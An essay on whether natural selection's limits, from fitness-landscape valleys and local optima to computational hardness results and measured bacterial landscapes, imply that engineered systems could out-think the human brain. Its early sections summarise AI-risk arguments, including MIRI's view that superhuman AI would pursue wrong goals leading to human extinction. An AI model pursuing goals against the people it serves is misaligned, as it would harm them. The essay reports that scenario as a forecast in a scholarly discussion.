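# Evolution, local optima and whether designed systems can outpace biological intelligence

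## The argument from evolution's limits and the terms it uses

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over the generations. It shaped the eye, the wing and the human brain, but it has known limits, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) build a forecast on them. Selection probably did not find the best thinking system that physics allows, they reason, so people who set out to build one may eventually do better, much as they built aircraft that fly faster than any bird. The reasoning has five steps:

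1. Natural selection changes organisms by small steps, and each step has to pay off when it occurs, because selection has no foresight.
2. A process that works this way can stop short of the best design.
3. The human brain came out of this process.
4. Designers are free of some of its limits. They can plan ahead, change many parts at once and use materials that no cell can make.
5. Designed systems can therefore come to think better than the human brain.

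In this argument, a designed system is anything people make to achieve a stated goal. The term includes AI systems whose inner workings come from automated training rather than from engineers specifying each part.

Step 2 establishes only that selection can stop short, but the conclusion requires that it did stop short with the brain, and by a margin that engineers can find. Step 1 also simplifies a little, since chance sometimes spreads a useless or mildly harmful mutation through a small population.

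### Who argues this, and why it matters for AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, illustrates evolution's slowness in the blog post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) by calculating how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread through a whole population. It takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the mutation's reproductive advantage. If carriers leave 3% more offspring than everyone else (*s* = 0.03), which is a large advantage for a mutation, it takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, it takes 2,763 generations, or about 70,000 years for a species that breeds at 25.

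Most helpful mutations die out by chance while they are still rare. The chance that a new one spreads is about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance. A mutation that helps only in combination with another gene is even less likely to spread. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A, and only 1% of the population carries A. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B spreads only after A becomes common, which may take a thousand generations, and a third gene that depends on B spreads only after B becomes common. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, making some of them to serve others that do not exist yet.

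Yudkowsky conceded that biology was still ahead in places. For example, nobody could build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. A reader replied beneath the post that blind tinkering might be worthwhile if each trial took few enough resources. The reply is fair, and it bears on step 4 because a designer with a fast computer can also search by trial. The post's arithmetic is mostly about speed. Showing that evolution is stuck takes different evidence from showing that it is slow, because a slow process may still reach the best design given enough time, while a stuck one will not.

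The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of machines far beyond human ability to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits him with popularising the term "superintelligence" and states the premise that there is no reason to assume humans have reached the maximum degree of intelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory website, summarises the whole argument: evolution cannot think ahead, it works under heavy constraints that AI developers do not share, and humans are "just the first generally intelligent system that worked".

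In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes its case more briefly in *The Problem*. The first key point is that there is no ceiling on AI at the human level. The next points are that very capable systems will pursue goals and that these are likely to be the wrong ones, and the expected result is human extinction. The argument is much weaker without the first point, because a machine with bad goals and ordinary human ability is less dangerous, although a million fast copies of it might still be a large danger.

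The argument from evolution is only one of MIRI's supports for this first point. MIRI describes humans as a young species and says the width of the birth canal limited the growth of our brains. It also cites the speed of computer hardware and the record of game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human in three days. So the claim that AI has no human-level ceiling could be true even if the evolutionary argument fails. Showing that intelligence beyond the human brain's is possible would not show that anyone knows how to build it, and it has no bearing on what goals a machine would have.

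A system could be "better than a brain" and still have limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that even a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. They list Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky and Soares's among works on the risks.

A few writers reject the conclusion outright. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that human-type intelligence is the highest there can ever be, because natural selection does not act on gains in linguistic intelligence beyond a certain level. Even if that is true, it is a limit on only one process. Ruling out higher intelligence altogether would require a separate argument that intelligence has no other source. On its own, the claim about selection helps the other side, since it would explain why evolution stopped where it did.

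### Fitness landscapes and the giraffe's nerve

Step 2 depends on the idea of a fitness landscape, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Fitness is how well an organism with given genes survives and reproduces in a given environment. Thick fur, for example, raises fitness in the Arctic but lowers it in the Sahara. A genotype is the particular set of genes or stretch of DNA under study. A fitness landscape is a map of every possible genotype, in which height represents fitness and genotypes that differ by one mutation are next to each other.

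A population under selection moves uphill on this map and may reach a local optimum, or peak, which is a genotype that no single small change improves. The global optimum is the best genotype on the whole map, and it may lie elsewhere. Every path off a lower peak starts downhill, so a process that accepts only improvements stays there. Both terms depend on what the map includes. No genotype codes for a titanium skeleton, for example, so it is not a high peak that evolution missed.

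The standard example of a poor evolved design is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box. A direct route would be under a metre even in a giraffe, but the nerve runs down the neck into the chest, loops around a large blood vessel near the heart and climbs back up. Wedel (2011), in *A Monument of Inefficiency*, put the full path at close to 5 metres in the largest giraffes. In the dinosaur *Supersaurus*, whose neck was about 14 metres long, it would have been more than 28 metres.

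The detour comes from the way embryos grow. The nerve forms early, on the tail side of the arteries next to the heart, when the embryo has almost no neck and the path is short. Later the neck lengthens, and the heart and its arteries move down into the chest, dragging the nerve along. All living four-limbed vertebrates, from frogs to people, share this arrangement. In a short-necked ancestor, it would have been only a slight disadvantage.

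Rare human cases suggest why no long-necked animal has evolved a direct nerve to the larynx. In fewer than 1% of people, the nerve on the right side does run straight there, but these people also have an abnormal artery to the right arm. On the left side, a direct nerve occurs in about 0.04% of people, always together with a mirror-image arrangement of the internal organs. Nobody has direct nerves on both sides. No known mutation shortens the nerve and leaves everything else unchanged. An engineer could redraw the nerve's route alone, but an embryo would have to rebuild its main arteries, and the half-rebuilt versions would presumably do worse than the giraffe does now.

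The nerve therefore illustrates a local peak well, although Wedel calls it a developmental constraint, which is slightly different. Near a local peak, neighbouring variants arise but do worse, whereas under a developmental constraint the useful variant hardly ever arises, so selection has little chance to favour it. The nerve seems to fit both descriptions to some extent. It is also uncertain how much the nerve's length harms the giraffe. Thicker, better-insulated fibres partly make up for the length by carrying signals faster, and the three or four wasted metres may have little effect on how many calves an animal leaves.

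### The retina, a flaw that may not be one

A second famous example, the vertebrate retina, has held up less well. The retina is the sheet of light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (2025) describes how light falls directly on the light-sensing cells in squid and their relatives, but first has to cross several layers of other cells in vertebrates. According to Science News, these layers are up to a fifth of a millimetre thick. They scatter some of the light and blur the image.

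In *The Ancestor's Tale* (2004), Richard Dawkins gave the best-known account of the backwards vertebrate retina as bad design. The biologist Nathan Lents, who wrote a book on human design errors, still defends that view, but he grants in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) that vertebrate eyes are in many ways more advanced than those of squid and octopuses.

Some vision scientists now think the inverted retina of vertebrates has advantages. Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, argued that it is the better solution where space is limited, above all in small eyes. A camera-type eye needs a gap between the lens and the light sensors, and the inverted retina fits the nerve cells into that gap. Putting them behind the sensors would make the eyeball bigger. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Current Biology*, also argued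 that the inverted design has many benefits, which evolution might never have exploited if the eye had started out the other way round.

The optical penalty may also be smaller than it looks. Müller glia, support cells in the retina, act as light cables that guide yellow-green light through the nerve cells to the cone cells, according to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* (2022). Science News presented the same cells as a work-around for an apparent mistake. Both descriptions fit the facts, because a clever patch on a bad layout can look the same as a minor component of a good one.

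Evolutionary history probably helps explain the structure of vertebrate eyes. Ars Technica's *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026) reports a new theory that a distant ancestor lost its original paired eyes, and vertebrates later evolved two new ones from a single light-sensitive organ. If so, evolution built these eyes from what the ancestor had left, but they could still work well.

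On this evidence, the retina's design seems to be a trade-off, in which improving one trait worsens another. An engineer who turned the retina around would gain some light and lose some space. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of the eye and what the animal does with it, so it is hard to call a design defective before comparing whole eyes on a stated measure. The same caution applies to apparent defects of the brain.

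### Four reasons why an evolved design may fall short

Bostrom also co-wrote one of the more careful accounts of when evolution is hard to beat, *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). The paper is about improving people, for instance with drugs or genetic changes, rather than machines. Its "evolutionary heuristic" starts from respect for what selection achieved. Anyone who proposes an enhancement must answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can think of an answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

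They accept three kinds of answer. The first is *changed trade-offs*, where the body suits an environment people no longer live in. The second is *value discordance*, where people want something other than what raises fitness. The third is *evolutionary restrictions*, where selection could not produce the trait, got trapped in a local optimum, or has not had time. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) kept the scheme with slightly altered names. The scheme gives four separate reasons why an evolved design may disappoint an engineer when organisms are compared with machines.

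Evolution may be stuck at a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix, which is prone to infection that is often fatal without surgery. People would probably have been fitter without one. But a small appendix is more likely to become inflamed than a large one, so gradually shrinking it would increase the risk, and selection cannot remove the whole organ in one step. The later paper cautions that this explanation may be wrong. It also notes that evolution can escape some local optima over time. When a gene helps one trait and harms another, mutations in other genes usually cancel the harm eventually.

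A population can be trapped, just as a design can. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. It would be best if everyone had exactly one, but each child of two such parents has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies, and selection cannot change how genes pass from parent to child. A planner could get around this by genetically screening embryos, and so reach a state that selection cannot maintain.

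Evolution may be unable to build some things because of the materials available and the way organisms develop. DNA codes for proteins, and proteins work in water with weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that cells release in the reaction that powers most of their enzymes, so organisms are unlikely to evolve diamond teeth. Bostrom and Sandberg give high-performance silicon chips as another example. Their argument applies only if the result itself, and not merely one way of getting it, was out of evolution's reach. Evolution certainly could not have made the chips, but it is much harder to tell whether it could have produced nerve tissue capable of the thinking that silicon makes possible.

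In other cases, people value traits that selection did not favour, because selection acts only through effects on reproduction. Contraceptives are the plainest example, since being able to turn off fertility at will is useful to people but would have been disastrous for passing on their genes. Bostrom and Sandberg compare such cases to a BMW, which an ordinary technician could never design but could turn into a crude device for collecting rain. MIRI mentions that people are very far from optimal at mental arithmetic, a skill for which evolution did not optimise the brain. A pocket calculator beats the brain at arithmetic, but this tells us almost nothing about how good the brain is at the tasks that kept people alive.

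Finally, selection may have been too weak, or the need for a trait too recent. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a human population to half of it. They call the mutation recessive, meaning that it works only in people with two copies, but the figure fits a mutation that helps every carrier. A recessive mutation that rare would take far longer. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35% of the world's adults have it. Trade-offs can also change faster than genes do. A craving for high-calorie food was useful when meals were uncertain, but food became plentiful before genes could adapt.

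Only the first of these reasons, the local peak, is strictly the local-optimum argument, although discussions of AI often treat all four as one. Each has a different implication for engineers. If the brain is on a low peak, a better brain is possible with the same biological material and for the same purposes, so step 2 of the argument holds in full. If the material is the limit, engineers can outperform the brain by using a different material, even if their design is no better. If the brain evolved for other purposes, machines can do better than it by the engineers' measure and worse by evolution's. If selection was merely slow, a better design may be reachable through steady improvement, without first getting worse.

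Today's AI systems complicate step 4 because their developers use only some of the foresight that Yudkowsky ascribed to the programmer. MIRI describes these systems as "grown" rather than designed. It says the training process is much less random than natural selection but also finds simple workable solutions first and builds on them bit by bit. Such a process might have local peaks too.

### What to ask of each comparison

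AISafety.info opens its case with skyscrapers, bulldozers, aircraft and bridges, which are larger, stronger, faster and sturdier than people. These comparisons are true, but each uses the one measure on which the machine does better. A bulldozer is stronger than an ox, but it can't live on grass or reproduce. Any claim that engineers have beaten evolution therefore has to state the measure used, and whether it is the engineer's or the organism's.

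A machine can outperform its biological counterpart for decades while remaining less efficient. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a project that the research group AI Impacts started that year to compare how evolution and engineers have solved about thirty problems, including jumping, pumping blood and storing energy. The group hoped to learn what to expect from AI. It planned to measure how long engineers take to match evolution's best performance and then to double it. Separately, it planned to measure how much performance the first machines to match evolution deliver for the energy or mass they use, and how long engineers take to surpass evolution's efficiency as well.

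Machines that outperform animals do so partly because engineers have dropped constraints that animals face. An animal has to grow from a single cell, stay alive at every stage, repair itself and find its own fuel, while a machine is built in a factory and supplied with power. Dropping those demands is legitimate, since a computer doesn't need to reproduce. How far machines can surpass biological intelligence depends largely on whether the constraints engineers can drop are the same ones that held back the brain.

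## Models of fitness landscapes: can selection reach the highest peak?

Sewall Wright drew his 1932 fitness landscape to show why selection may not take a species to the highest peak. Selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", he wrote, but higher peaks may lie beyond valleys of lower fitness. Wright thought the central problem of evolution was to find a mechanism that keeps moving a species from lower peaks to higher ones. He drew the landscape as a contour map, but estimated that a true picture would need about 9,000 dimensions.

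Ronald Fisher, the other leading theorist of the time, thought a population should seldom get stuck on a lower peak because the landscape has so many dimensions. A genotype is a peak only if it is fitter than all its neighbours. A genotype with thousands of genes has thousands of neighbours, and at least one of them will nearly always be fitter.

If Fisher was right, selection should eventually do about as well as its materials allow. Step 2 of the argument from evolution's limits depends on Wright being right, at least for brains.

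### How two genes make a valley

Suppose every member of a population has genes a and b, which can mutate to A and B. Here are two ways the fitness values might turn out:

| Genotype | Fitness, with a valley | Fitness, without a valley |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| aB | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the landscape with a valley, either mutation alone lowers fitness by 10%, while both together raise it by 20%. Selection removes the single mutants, so the population stays at ab even though AB, two mutations away, is fitter. If the two effects added up, AB would have a fitness of 0.8. Its actual fitness is 1.2, and the difference of 0.4 measures the epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on the other genes present.

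Mutation A is harmful alongside b (fitness falls from 1.0 to 0.9) but beneficial alongside B (fitness rises from 0.9 to 1.2), which is called sign epistasis. Mutation B likewise switches between harmful and beneficial depending on A, and when both mutations do this, biologists call it reciprocal sign epistasis. Without the valley, only A switches. B is beneficial with either version of the other gene, so the population can reach the peak by gaining B and then A, though not by gaining A first.

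A landscape can't have a second peak unless reciprocal sign epistasis occurs somewhere on it, but reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't guarantee a second peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that a landscape with very many genes can have reciprocal sign epistasis between almost any two of them and still have a single peak. A biologist who finds a valley between two genes therefore hasn't shown that the population is stuck, because changes in other genes may offer a way round it.

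### Counting the peaks, and measuring what they cost

The simplest model of a whole landscape gives every genotype a random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. With *L* genes that each have two states, there are 2^*L* genotypes, and each has *L* neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest of the *L* + 1 genotypes made up of itself and its neighbours. All of them have the same chance of being the fittest, so that chance is 1/(*L* + 1), and the expected number of peaks is

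2^*L* / (*L* + 1).

For ten genes, the formula gives 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. For twenty, it gives nearly 50,000. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, point out that this formula alone almost settles the dispute between Fisher and Wright. As genes are added, the share of genotypes that are peaks shrinks towards zero, as Fisher argued, but the number of peaks grows without limit, as Wright feared.

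We can't work out from either fact how much a population loses by stopping on an ordinary peak. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak on a ten-gene random landscape is 11/12 high, or about 0.92, by a formula that Srivastava and colleagues give. The best genotype is close to 1, so engineers who found it would gain only about 9%. But if fitness follows a bell curve, the average peak lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best genotype about 3.2, which leaves far more room for improvement with the same number of peaks. Anyone who expects machines to beat the brain by a wide margin must assume something like the second kind of landscape, and we can't distinguish the two kinds by counting peaks.

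Purely random landscapes are also unrealistic, since one mutation rarely reshuffles everything about an organism. In 1989 Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published the NK model, in which the amount of interaction can vary. It has *N* genes, and each one's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* others:

*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ and its *K* partners), summed over all *N* genes.

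Here *x*ᵢ is the state of gene *i*, and *f*ᵢ is a table of 2^(*K*+1) numbers, usually random, with one entry for each combination of states. Some versions divide the total by *N*, which doesn't change the location of the peaks.

When *K* = 0, each gene's best state doesn't depend on the other genes, so there is one peak and the mutations that lead to it help in any order. When *K* = *N* − 1, every gene depends on every other and the landscape is fully random. In between, the number of peaks rises with *K*. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* reports a simulated landscape with *N* = 10 and *K* = 2 that had 8 peaks, compared with the 93 expected on a fully random landscape.

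In theory, landscapes with fewer peaks are not necessarily easier to cross. An NK landscape with a small fixed *K* and very many genes has relatively few peaks, but almost no upward paths between distant genotypes. This is because some pairs of genes block each other whatever the rest of the genome looks like, and every long route runs into such a pair. Long upward paths are much more common on fully random landscapes, and they are also common on random landscapes with a slight overall slope towards one good genotype. Most laboratory landscapes fall between the smooth and the fully random, so neither extreme is a reliable guide to them.

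Srivastava and colleagues conclude that no measure of a landscape's shape reliably predicts where populations end up. They propose a measure based on outcomes, "navigational ruggedness", which is 1 minus the expected fitness of the peak a population reaches, with fitness expressed as a fraction of the highest peak's. In the two-gene valley above, a population that starts at a random genotype is equally likely to finish at ab or at AB. Its navigational ruggedness is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 1.0/1.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.08, an average loss of 8%. The argument about brains depends on this quantity, but calculating it requires knowing the heights of the peaks and how populations move, and both are unknown for any whole animal.

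### Ways past a valley

In the models so far, selection acts alone on a uniform population, one mutation at a time. Real populations can cross or get around a fitness valley in several ways, each with its own requirements.

Wright's answer was genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Drift can spread a harmful mutation if it reduces fitness by less than about one divided by the population size. A mutation that lowers fitness by 10%, like A or B in the example, can spread this way only in a group of about ten. One that lowers it by 0.1% can spread in a group of about a thousand. Wright therefore imagined a species split into many small local groups. In this "shifting balance" theory, as Coyne et al. (1997) describe it in their critique, drift takes a few groups across a valley, selection lifts them to the new peak, and groups on higher peaks send out more migrants, who spread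 the better genes through the species. This requires shallow valleys and groups isolated enough for drift to act, but not so isolated that the better genes never spread. Small size can have another advantage. In simulations that Srivastava and colleagues review, the first peak a population reached was often highest at an intermediate population size, because very large populations favour the biggest immediate gains and explore less of the landscape.

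Large populations can cross a valley while the intermediate genotypes stay rare, a process biologists call stochastic tunnelling. Suppose each gene mutates once in a million births. Mutation keeps producing Ab and aB and selection keeps removing them, so together they make up about 1 in 50,000 of the population. Among a billion bacteria that is 20,000 individuals, and about once in 50 generations one of them produces an AB offspring, which has roughly a one-in-three chance of taking over. In a population of 10,000, the first AB would take about five million generations to appear. A higher mutation rate would shorten the wait, but selection does not adjust the rate to help populations reach distant peaks. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that on rugged landscapes the rate typically evolves to a low value.

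Sex reshuffles parents' genes in their offspring, a process called recombination. This helps a population climb a peak by bringing together helpful mutations that arose in different individuals, but once the population is there, it also breaks up the combinations that could lead to a higher one. The first AB individual has to mate with an ab. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, half of the AB combinations break up in each generation, so an AB parent leaves on average 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 AB offspring and the line dies out. AB can spread only if recombination separates the two genes less than one time in six, so they must lie fairly close together on the same chromosome.

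Populations can sometimes get around a fitness valley without losing fitness. For example, many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. If fitness depends on the shape, a population can drift among these sequences until it is one mutation away from a fitter one. A set of equally fit genotypes connected by mutations is called a neutral network. Simulations of several realistic systems suggest that these networks make good targets much easier to reach, even when fitness is assigned at random. But drift takes time and has no direction. In one simulated landscape of body shapes, 32% of populations were still drifting after a million steps, and the other 68% had stopped on a local peak.

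A change of environment can turn a valley into a slope. If Ab does better than ab in dry years, it may spread during a run of them, and B can follow when wet years return. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* recommends alternating the selection pressure in laboratory evolution, because constant pressure tends to hold a population on the nearest peak. This works only if the change favors an intermediate that leads to a higher peak, and lasts long enough for that intermediate to spread.

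A third gene can also provide a detour. Suppose mutation C gives these fitnesses: abc 1.0, abC 1.05, AbC 1.1, ABC 1.15, ABc 1.2. The population gains C, then A, then B, and finally loses C again. Its fitness rises at every step, and it reaches the peak that was previously out of reach. This illustrates Fisher's point that the more genes there are, the more likely it is that one of them offers such a path. Still, in simulations by some of the same authors, adding more possible states for each gene increased the number of paths to the highest peak but lowered the chance that a population took one of them, because paths to other places multiplied too.

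The ways out of a valley depend heavily on the organism. Bacterial populations are large enough for tunnelling, but those of large animals are not, and sex tends to break up their rare double mutants. A deep valley between two genes therefore probably stops large animals unless a detour exists, though their small populations do drift across shallow valleys more easily. The forecast about brains would require deep valleys without detours, and we can't tell from the models alone whether the brain's evolution met any.

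### Landscapes where even the nearest peak is out of reach

Wright assumed that selection easily reaches the nearest peak. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev questioned this by treating evolution as a search procedure and asking how the number of steps grows with the number of genes, *N*. Computer scientists consider a search feasible if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *N*² or *N*³. With 100 genes, *N*² is 10,000, whereas 2^*N*, an example of exponential growth, is about 10^30.

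Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that finding a local peak in the NK model is "PLS-complete" once *K* is 2 or more. A problem is in the class PLS (polynomial local search) if there are fast procedures for producing a starting candidate, scoring any candidate, and either finding a better neighbour or confirming that none exists. Evolution on a landscape fits this description, with the genotype as the candidate and its fitness as the score. Each step is fast, but reaching a peak may take very many steps. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast solution to any one would give a fast solution to every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no such solution exists, but nobody has proved it.

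The proof translates a known hard puzzle into a landscape. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of conditions, each worth some points, such as 5 points for "switch 3 on or switch 7 off". The task is to find a setting that no single flip improves. Kaznatcheev makes one gene for each switch and one for each condition. A condition's gene depends on its own state and on two switches, so *K* = 2. It contributes the condition's points if the switches satisfy it, plus one extra point if the gene is on. Turning these genes on always raises fitness, so they are all on at every peak, and the rest of the landscape is exactly the original puzzle. A fast way to find peaks would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

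When *K* is 1 or less, even the global optimum is quick to find, but in this version of the model each gene's table then includes at most one partner. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) notes that pairwise interactions are enough to make finding a peak intractable if any number of pairs may interact.

A related result holds without any unproved assumptions. On some NK landscapes with *K* = 2, every upward path from certain starting genotypes to any peak is exponentially long, so choosing the best mutation at each step wouldn't help.

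Even a single peak can be slow to reach. Landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis have only one peak, and a short path to it always exists, with one step for each gene that has to change, but selection can miss that path. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, describes a six-gene landscape whose peak is two mutations from the start. A population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes 14 steps to reach it, because the fittest first mutation leads away from the short path. With 2*n* genes, the same construction takes 2^(*n*+1) − 2 steps. For 120 genes that is about 2.3 × 10^18 steps, which at one step per second would take roughly five times the age of the universe.

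In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev called landscapes "hard" if reaching any local peak can take an infeasible time. A species on a hard landscape may never have been at a local optimum, and small helpful mutations may remain available to it indefinitely. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long a population takes to find a target sequence. On many landscapes, the time grew exponentially with the length of the sequence, even where selection favoured changes toward the target over a broad area.

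A population on a hard landscape can be far below a peak even when no single mutation would improve it much. It fairly quickly reaches a genotype that no single mutation improves by more than, for example, 1%. The advantage of the best available mutation then shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/*t* after *t* steps in the landscapes that Kaznatcheev built. If the advantage is exactly 1/*t*, fitness grows a thousandfold between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, although none of those steps gains more than 0.1%. So evidence that the brain has few useful mutations left, each with a tiny effect, would not show that it is near its best possible form.

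### How much this helps the argument about brains

Hard landscapes would support step 2, because the climb on them takes too long for evolution to reach even the nearest peak. Of the four reasons why an evolved design may fall short, this is closer to selection having had too little time than to a local optimum. Better versions would then be one small change away, with no valley to cross.

We do not know whether real organisms live on such landscapes. The proofs show that hard landscapes can exist, but Kaznatcheev says they do not show that such landscapes are common. He suggests some candidates, including a yeast gene that still has fitter neighbours and laboratory bacteria whose fitness has kept rising for tens of thousands of generations, but neither is proof. As he conceded in 2013, a population may also keep improving because it hops between peaks that are easy to find. Apparently useless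 body parts such as wisdom teeth and the appendix are no better as evidence, since he grants that there may be no small mutation that removes them.

Srivastava and colleagues are more sceptical and warn against drawing conclusions about nature from this work, since nobody knows whether hard landscapes occur there, and they consider the models behind it gross oversimplifications of evolution. They also list as an open question how drift and tunnelling would change the length of the climb. This matters for the slow single-peaked landscape, for example, because its peak is two mutations from the start, so a population large enough to produce every double mutant should find it almost at once.

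How genes interact also strongly affects the length of a climb. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, studied landscapes with two-state genes that interact in pairs. If the network of interactions has no loops, or if no gene interacts with more than two others, every climb takes at most about *N*² steps, where *N* is the number of genes. Networks with loops in which genes have up to three partners can allow exponentially long climbs. In 2026, *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* proposed judging difficulty by the size of the smallest set of genes that includes at least one member of every interacting pair. Nobody has mapped all the interactions among the genes that build a brain, so we can't yet apply these tests to them.

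The PLS result also applies to designers, because it covers any procedure that runs in polynomial time, including one that reads all the interaction tables instead of testing genotypes one by one. If the common belief about PLS is right, human engineers with fast computers have no efficient general method for finding peaks on these landscapes either, and foresight doesn't help them unless there is a short path to a peak or some structure they can use to find one.

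Foresight can help enormously where shortcuts exist. In the 120-gene example, an engineer could try every possible pair of changes, of which there are only 7,140, and find the peak that selection alone would need 10^18 steps to reach. This example is the strongest support for step 4 of the argument, but it is artificial and was built to mislead selection as badly as possible.

Engineers only need a design that beats the brain on some stated measure, even if it isn't at a peak. On a hard landscape, better designs remain available to both engineers and evolution, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. Engineers can run a trial in seconds rather than a generation. They can also choose a landscape that is easier to search by building from separate modules with few connections, whereas evolution has to work with the interactions it inherited. However, the best modular design may be worse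 than the best densely connected one, and neither theory nor experiment has established how much intelligence depends on dense connections.

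## Bacteria in the laboratory: fitness landscapes measured

Theory doesn't settle which kind of fitness landscape real organisms live on, so biologists have begun to measure some. They mostly use bacteria, because they can edit bacterial DNA precisely, grow billions of cells in a flask and count which variants multiply. Some teams measure the fitness of nearly every variant of a short stretch of DNA, then simulate evolution on the resulting landscape. Richard Lenski's group has instead let whole bacteria evolve since 1988 and recorded how much their fitness increases.

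### A quarter of a million versions of one gene

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the largest maps. It covers part of the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs to grow. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks DHFR, but some mutations in the gene make the bacterium resistant. The team varied nine neighbouring DNA letters in the gene, which code for three amino acids (protein building blocks) at positions 26, 27 and 28 of the enzyme. Each letter can be A, C, G or T, so there are 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions.

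The team made these versions inside living bacteria with CRISPR, a tool for rewriting DNA at a chosen place. Most changes to an essential enzyme destroy it, so the researchers gave the cells a spare enzyme, which they switched on during the editing and left off during the test. They grew all the versions together for 14 hours, in six parallel cultures, with enough trimethoprim to halve normal growth. They sequenced the DNA before and after to see which versions had become more common, and scored each one against the natural gene. They scored 261,382 versions, or 99.7% of the total.

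About 93% of the versions produced an enzyme that didn't work. Removing the nonworking versions that had no working neighbour left a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes and 514 peaks. At 408 of these peaks, the bacteria did worse than with the natural gene. The 74 peaks that the team called high all have aspartate or glutamate, two chemically similar amino acids, at position 27, and give at least a hundred times the normal resistance to trimethoprim.

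The team simulated a million populations, each of which started at a random genotype and took one helpful mutation at a time until none was left. Of these, 76.5% finished on a high peak, after 5.6 mutations on average. Wright would have expected most to get stuck on one of the many low peaks. In a more detailed simulation, which tracked individual bacteria, 73.1% reached a high peak, and the median successful population took about 4,900 generations.

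The high peaks are easy to reach because so many genotypes have an upward path to them. A typical high peak has an upward path from 69% of all genotypes, while a typical low peak has one from just 28 genotypes. Whether a population reaches a high peak therefore depends mostly on where it starts. About 77% of genotypes have an upward path to at least two high peaks, which is almost exactly the same as the share of populations that reached one. Most of the populations that failed to reach one started from a genotype with no upward path to any high peak.

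### Does "easily navigable" hold up?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got 76.4%, which supports the original figure, but they disagreed about how surprising it is. They found an error in Papkou and colleagues' estimate that the landscape has about as many peaks as a fully random one. When they shuffled the measured fitness values among all the genotypes, they got 5,913 peaks on average, or 1,487 if they shuffled only the working versions. The real landscape has 514, so it is much smoother than a random one, and populations should find it easier to climb.

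Li and Zhang also put back the dead versions that the first team had removed, which gave a full landscape with 4,055 peaks. In the original analysis, 74 of the 514 peaks, or 14%, were high, so Li and Zhang counted the highest 14% of peaks in the full landscape as high. In their simulations, 69.1% of populations reached one of these high peaks.

They then applied the same rule to five other published landscapes, including those of a yeast gene, the part of the coronavirus spike that attaches to human cells, and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. Across all six, the share of populations that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. The anemone protein had the lowest share, not much above the 25% or so that Li and Zhang found on simulated random landscapes.

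They also compared each real landscape with simulated ones of the same size and similar ruggedness, in which fitness falls steadily with distance from one best genotype, with random variation added. The real landscapes were about as easy to climb as the simulated ones, or harder. This doesn't support the idea that real genes are unusually easy for evolution to improve.

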